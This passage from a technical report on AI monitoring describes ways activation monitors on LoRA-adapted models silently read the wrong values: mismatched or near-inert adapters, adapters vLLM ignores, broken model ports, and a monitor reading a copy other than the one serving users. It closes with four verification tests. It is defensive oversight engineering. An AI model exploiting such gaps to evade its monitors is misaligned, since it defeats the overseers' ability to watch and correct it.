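The best-measured case involves adapters that differed from what their public pages suggested. Aharon and colleagues studied how much merging several adapters harms a model's existing skills. Two adapters on their original list, both offered for Llama 3.1, were unsuitable. One had a total norm of 0.02, so it barely changed the model. The other had a norm of about 46 and, according to its configuration file, had been trained on Llama 3, an earlier version.

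The researchers merged different sets of adapters at full strength and tested each result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Adapters merged into Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| Four accepted adapters | 61.5% |
| The four and the near-zero adapter | 61.2% |
| The four and the Llama 3 adapter | 38.1% |
| The four and both rejected adapters | 36.7% |
| Original list: two accepted and both rejected | 49.1% |

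Merging looked 12.4 points more harmful on the original list than on the accepted set. Nearly all of this difference came from the Llama 3 adapter rather than the near-zero adapter.

Aharon and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between model versions, but the experiment doesn't rule out other properties of the adapter as the cause. Its norm was nearly three times that of the largest accepted adapter, and its training may have harmed mathematical performance on any base model. Running it on Llama 3 would help distinguish these explanations.

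The near-zero adapter could be the more misleading of the two for testing a monitor. A frozen probe would pass every test on it because the activations would be almost identical to the base model's. An engineer could take this as evidence that the probe tolerates adapters.

The researchers also sampled 80 adapters from Hugging Face searches, 40 each for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and version 0.3 of Mistral 7B Instruct. Only six passed their checks. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model and 11 had a norm below the required minimum of 1. These figures overstate the number of faulty adapters. An adapter that correctly names version 0.2 of Mistral counts as a mismatch, though it would work with version 0.2. The minimum norm is also somewhat arbitrary. The accepted adapter with a norm of 1.07 lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.3 points on its own, so one with a norm of 0.9 is not necessarily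 inactive.

A quick check of the model's outputs on ten short prompts revealed only one of the two problems. The near-zero adapter never changed the most likely next token. The mismatched Llama 3 adapter did not stand out, because it changed that token on 20% of the prompts and the accepted adapters changed it on 20% to 40%.

### Adapters that the server ignored

A server can load an adapter without applying all of it. When vLLM activates an adapter, it searches the adapter for weights matching each of the model's adaptable layers. If it finds none for a layer, it clears that layer's slot and logs only a debug message, which most operators never display. This is correct when the adapter covers only a few layers, but the same thing happens when the weights exist under a name the server doesn't recognise.

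Developers may train an adapter on the text-only version of a model and then serve it on a version that also accepts images, in which the language layers have longer names. Recent vLLM code includes a function that translates between the two sets of names. In mixture-of-experts models, which choose among several MLPs for each token, one layer can appear under two names. According to a comment in the code, treating these as separate layers would load the adapter under the first name and then erase it under the second. The code now links both names to a single wrapper to prevent this.

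Settings can also cause problems. vLLM supports two file layouts for mixture-of-experts adapters, and in one mode the operator has to state which layout a file uses. The server doesn't check this setting, so if it is wrong, the adapter loads without an error, but its weights go into the wrong places and the model produces garbage. Operators can also assign a default adapter to each type of input, such as images or audio. If a prompt contains two types with separate default adapters, vLLM applies neither, because it allows only one adapter per prompt.

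Red Hat recorded a problem of this kind in its Enterprise Linux AI product. A newer version of vLLM stopped with an error when it ran the company's pipelines. Staff concluded that the pipelines had also been broken on older versions, which raised no error, and that this had affected how accurately the LoRA adapters classified text. One proposed workaround was to empty the adapters' configuration entry that lists extra modules to save.

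The forum thread on 4-bit models shows how fixing a loading error can leave a fault that raises no error. vLLM first rejected the user's adapter because the file contained embedding weights, which the server didn't support in an adapter file. A reply, apparently automated, suggested deleting every entry without "lora" in its name. That is harmless if the embeddings are unchanged copies of the base model's, but if the developer had trained them, the shortened file would load without an error and produce a different model from the one trained. After the user filtered the file, the server answered as the base model and seemed to ignore the adapter. Another reply attributed this to the type of quantization, but the user did not confirm the cause.

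A monitor running on that server would have correctly reported the base model's activations, since the base model was producing the answers. The danger would arise when someone fixed the server, because the adapter would then begin to act on a model whose monitor had never been tested with that adapter.

### Instruments that read the wrong values

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (October 2026) reported faults in the measuring software in *Human Interventions as Labels*. They were studying why models ask unnecessary questions, and trained probes on the activations at the last token of each prompt. For OLMo-3 7B, they used a port, a reimplementation of the model for their analysis software. The port left one of the attention weights unfilled, so different prompts produced bit-for-bit identical activations at the last token.

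The fault showed up in a simple check that two different prompts give different activations at the last position. The researchers then switched to software that runs the original model's own code. No adapter was involved, but the same error would defeat any monitor at that position. Switching adapters on and off might not reveal the error, because the readings could change with the adapter and still contain nothing about the prompt.

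The same team fed an SAE activations that differed from those it was trained on. The SAE was trained on unmodified activations, but the team's software had rewritten the weights of Gemma 2 2B in a way that changed the residual stream. A reconstruction error of 8.65 prompted them to investigate, and they found the mismatch by reading the code. Correcting it only lowered the error to 8.58, because the error measure was unsuitable for their nearly identical pairs of prompts. With a more suitable measure, the corrected error was 0.18. The high error led them to a real mismatch, but it came mostly from the original measure, which could not have confirmed the fix.

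A forum user wanted to experiment with SAE features by uploading a handwritten rank-1 adapter to a hosted service. This works if some part of the activation is nearly the same for every token. Matrix A reads that constant part, and B turns it into a fixed vector, such as a feature's direction, which the adapter adds at every token. But the user had overlooked that the SAE was for the base model, while the service accepted adapters only for the instruction-tuned version. The user reported no measurement of how badly the features would have worked.

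Other failures are plausible but have no published case here, such as assigning rows to the wrong adapter, keeping an old threshold after an in-place reload, and attaching a monitor to the base layer inside an adapted one. vLLM also computes the base output before passing it to a function that adds the adapter's part. If that function changes the array in place, a monitor that stored a reference to the base output, rather than a copy, would later read the full output instead. Li and colleagues' implementation copies the base output before this step.

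### A test sequence

Four tests of whether a monitor receives the right activations would catch most of these failures. The monitor's accuracy and threshold need separate checks. An engineer should run the four tests in the deployed software, because a hook that works in PEFT may not work in vLLM.

**1. An untrained adapter must reproduce the base activations.** A new LoRA adapter has B = 0, so it should change nothing. Shire and Kim required the activations to match within 0.0001 at all 17 layers they studied before accepting results from trained adapters, and theirs matched exactly. The base readings should come from an unmodified copy of the model, without the monitoring software, so that the test also detects software that rewrites weights. Zavattari and colleagues' check with two different prompts is worth adding, in case the same faulty port produced both sets of readings.

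Both runs should use the same type of GPU. When Shire and Kim ran identical weights on two types, only one of the 17 layers matched exactly, and the differences exceeded their limit of 0.0001. The monitor's false-positive rate, however, changed by less than 0.3% of its value. Initialisation methods that alter the base weights, such as OLoRA, need a different starting point for this test.

**2. A trained adapter must change the activations at and after its first insertion site.** Readings before that site should match the base model's for the same tokens. From that site on, they should differ on at least some tokens, or for activated LoRA, only on tokens from the invocation sequence onward. A near-zero adapter fails this test, as does one that the server ignores. A hook on the base layer also fails at the first site, but it can pass at later sites, so there the engineer has to compare the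 base layer's output with the wrapper's.

Passing a check for changes in the residual stream doesn't show that the whole adapter is active. If the server applies the update only in block 1, the residual stream still changes from that block onward.

**3. Runtime and merged readings must agree.** The engineer merges the adapter into a fresh copy of the base model with a different program, such as PEFT, so that both versions are unlikely to have the same loading error. The size of any disagreement should be measured against the adapter's own effect:

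‖h_merged − h_runtime‖ / ‖h_runtime − h_base‖.

Suppose the activations have length 1,000, the adapter changes them by 20, and rounding adds a disagreement of 1. The ratio of the disagreement to the adapter's change is 1/20, or 0.05. If the merged copy lost the adapter entirely, the ratio would be 1. Measured against the whole activation, the same loss would be only 2% and could be mistaken for rounding error.

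This test can reveal modules that the server skipped, an update lost to rounding, and hooks on the base layer or bottleneck, which don't survive merging. It doesn't apply to activated LoRA, because no single merged weight can treat tokens before and after the invocation point differently.

**4. Monitored and served outputs must match.** The engineer sends the same prompts to the public service and the monitored model, then compares the input tokens and next-token probabilities. A difference can mean that users are getting answers from the base model while the monitor reads an adapted copy, or that the two systems format prompts differently. Zavattari and colleagues required their generating and measuring software to tokenize each prompt identically. They also checked that the unmodified model behaved the same way in both parts of their experiment, and found a program that ran past the end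 of an answer. This error had made the base model look worse than it was and every edited model look better by comparison.

The test should include a mixed batch. The engineer runs a prompt alone under each adapter, then runs all the versions in one batch with a base-model request. Each adapter's reading should match the one from its solo run, apart from small numerical differences. If the readings are swapped, the monitor is matching them to the wrong rows. Repeating the test after an adapter reload can also reveal an old cache or a monitored copy that still has the old weights.

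An adapter for the wrong base version can pass all four tests, because each runs it on the same wrong base. An engineer can catch this by comparing the base model named in the adapter's configuration with the one on the server, and confirming the server's files with a hash. The configuration could be wrong, so the engineer should also measure accuracy on a longer task, like the mathematics test that revealed the problem with the Llama 3 adapter when ten short prompts did not.
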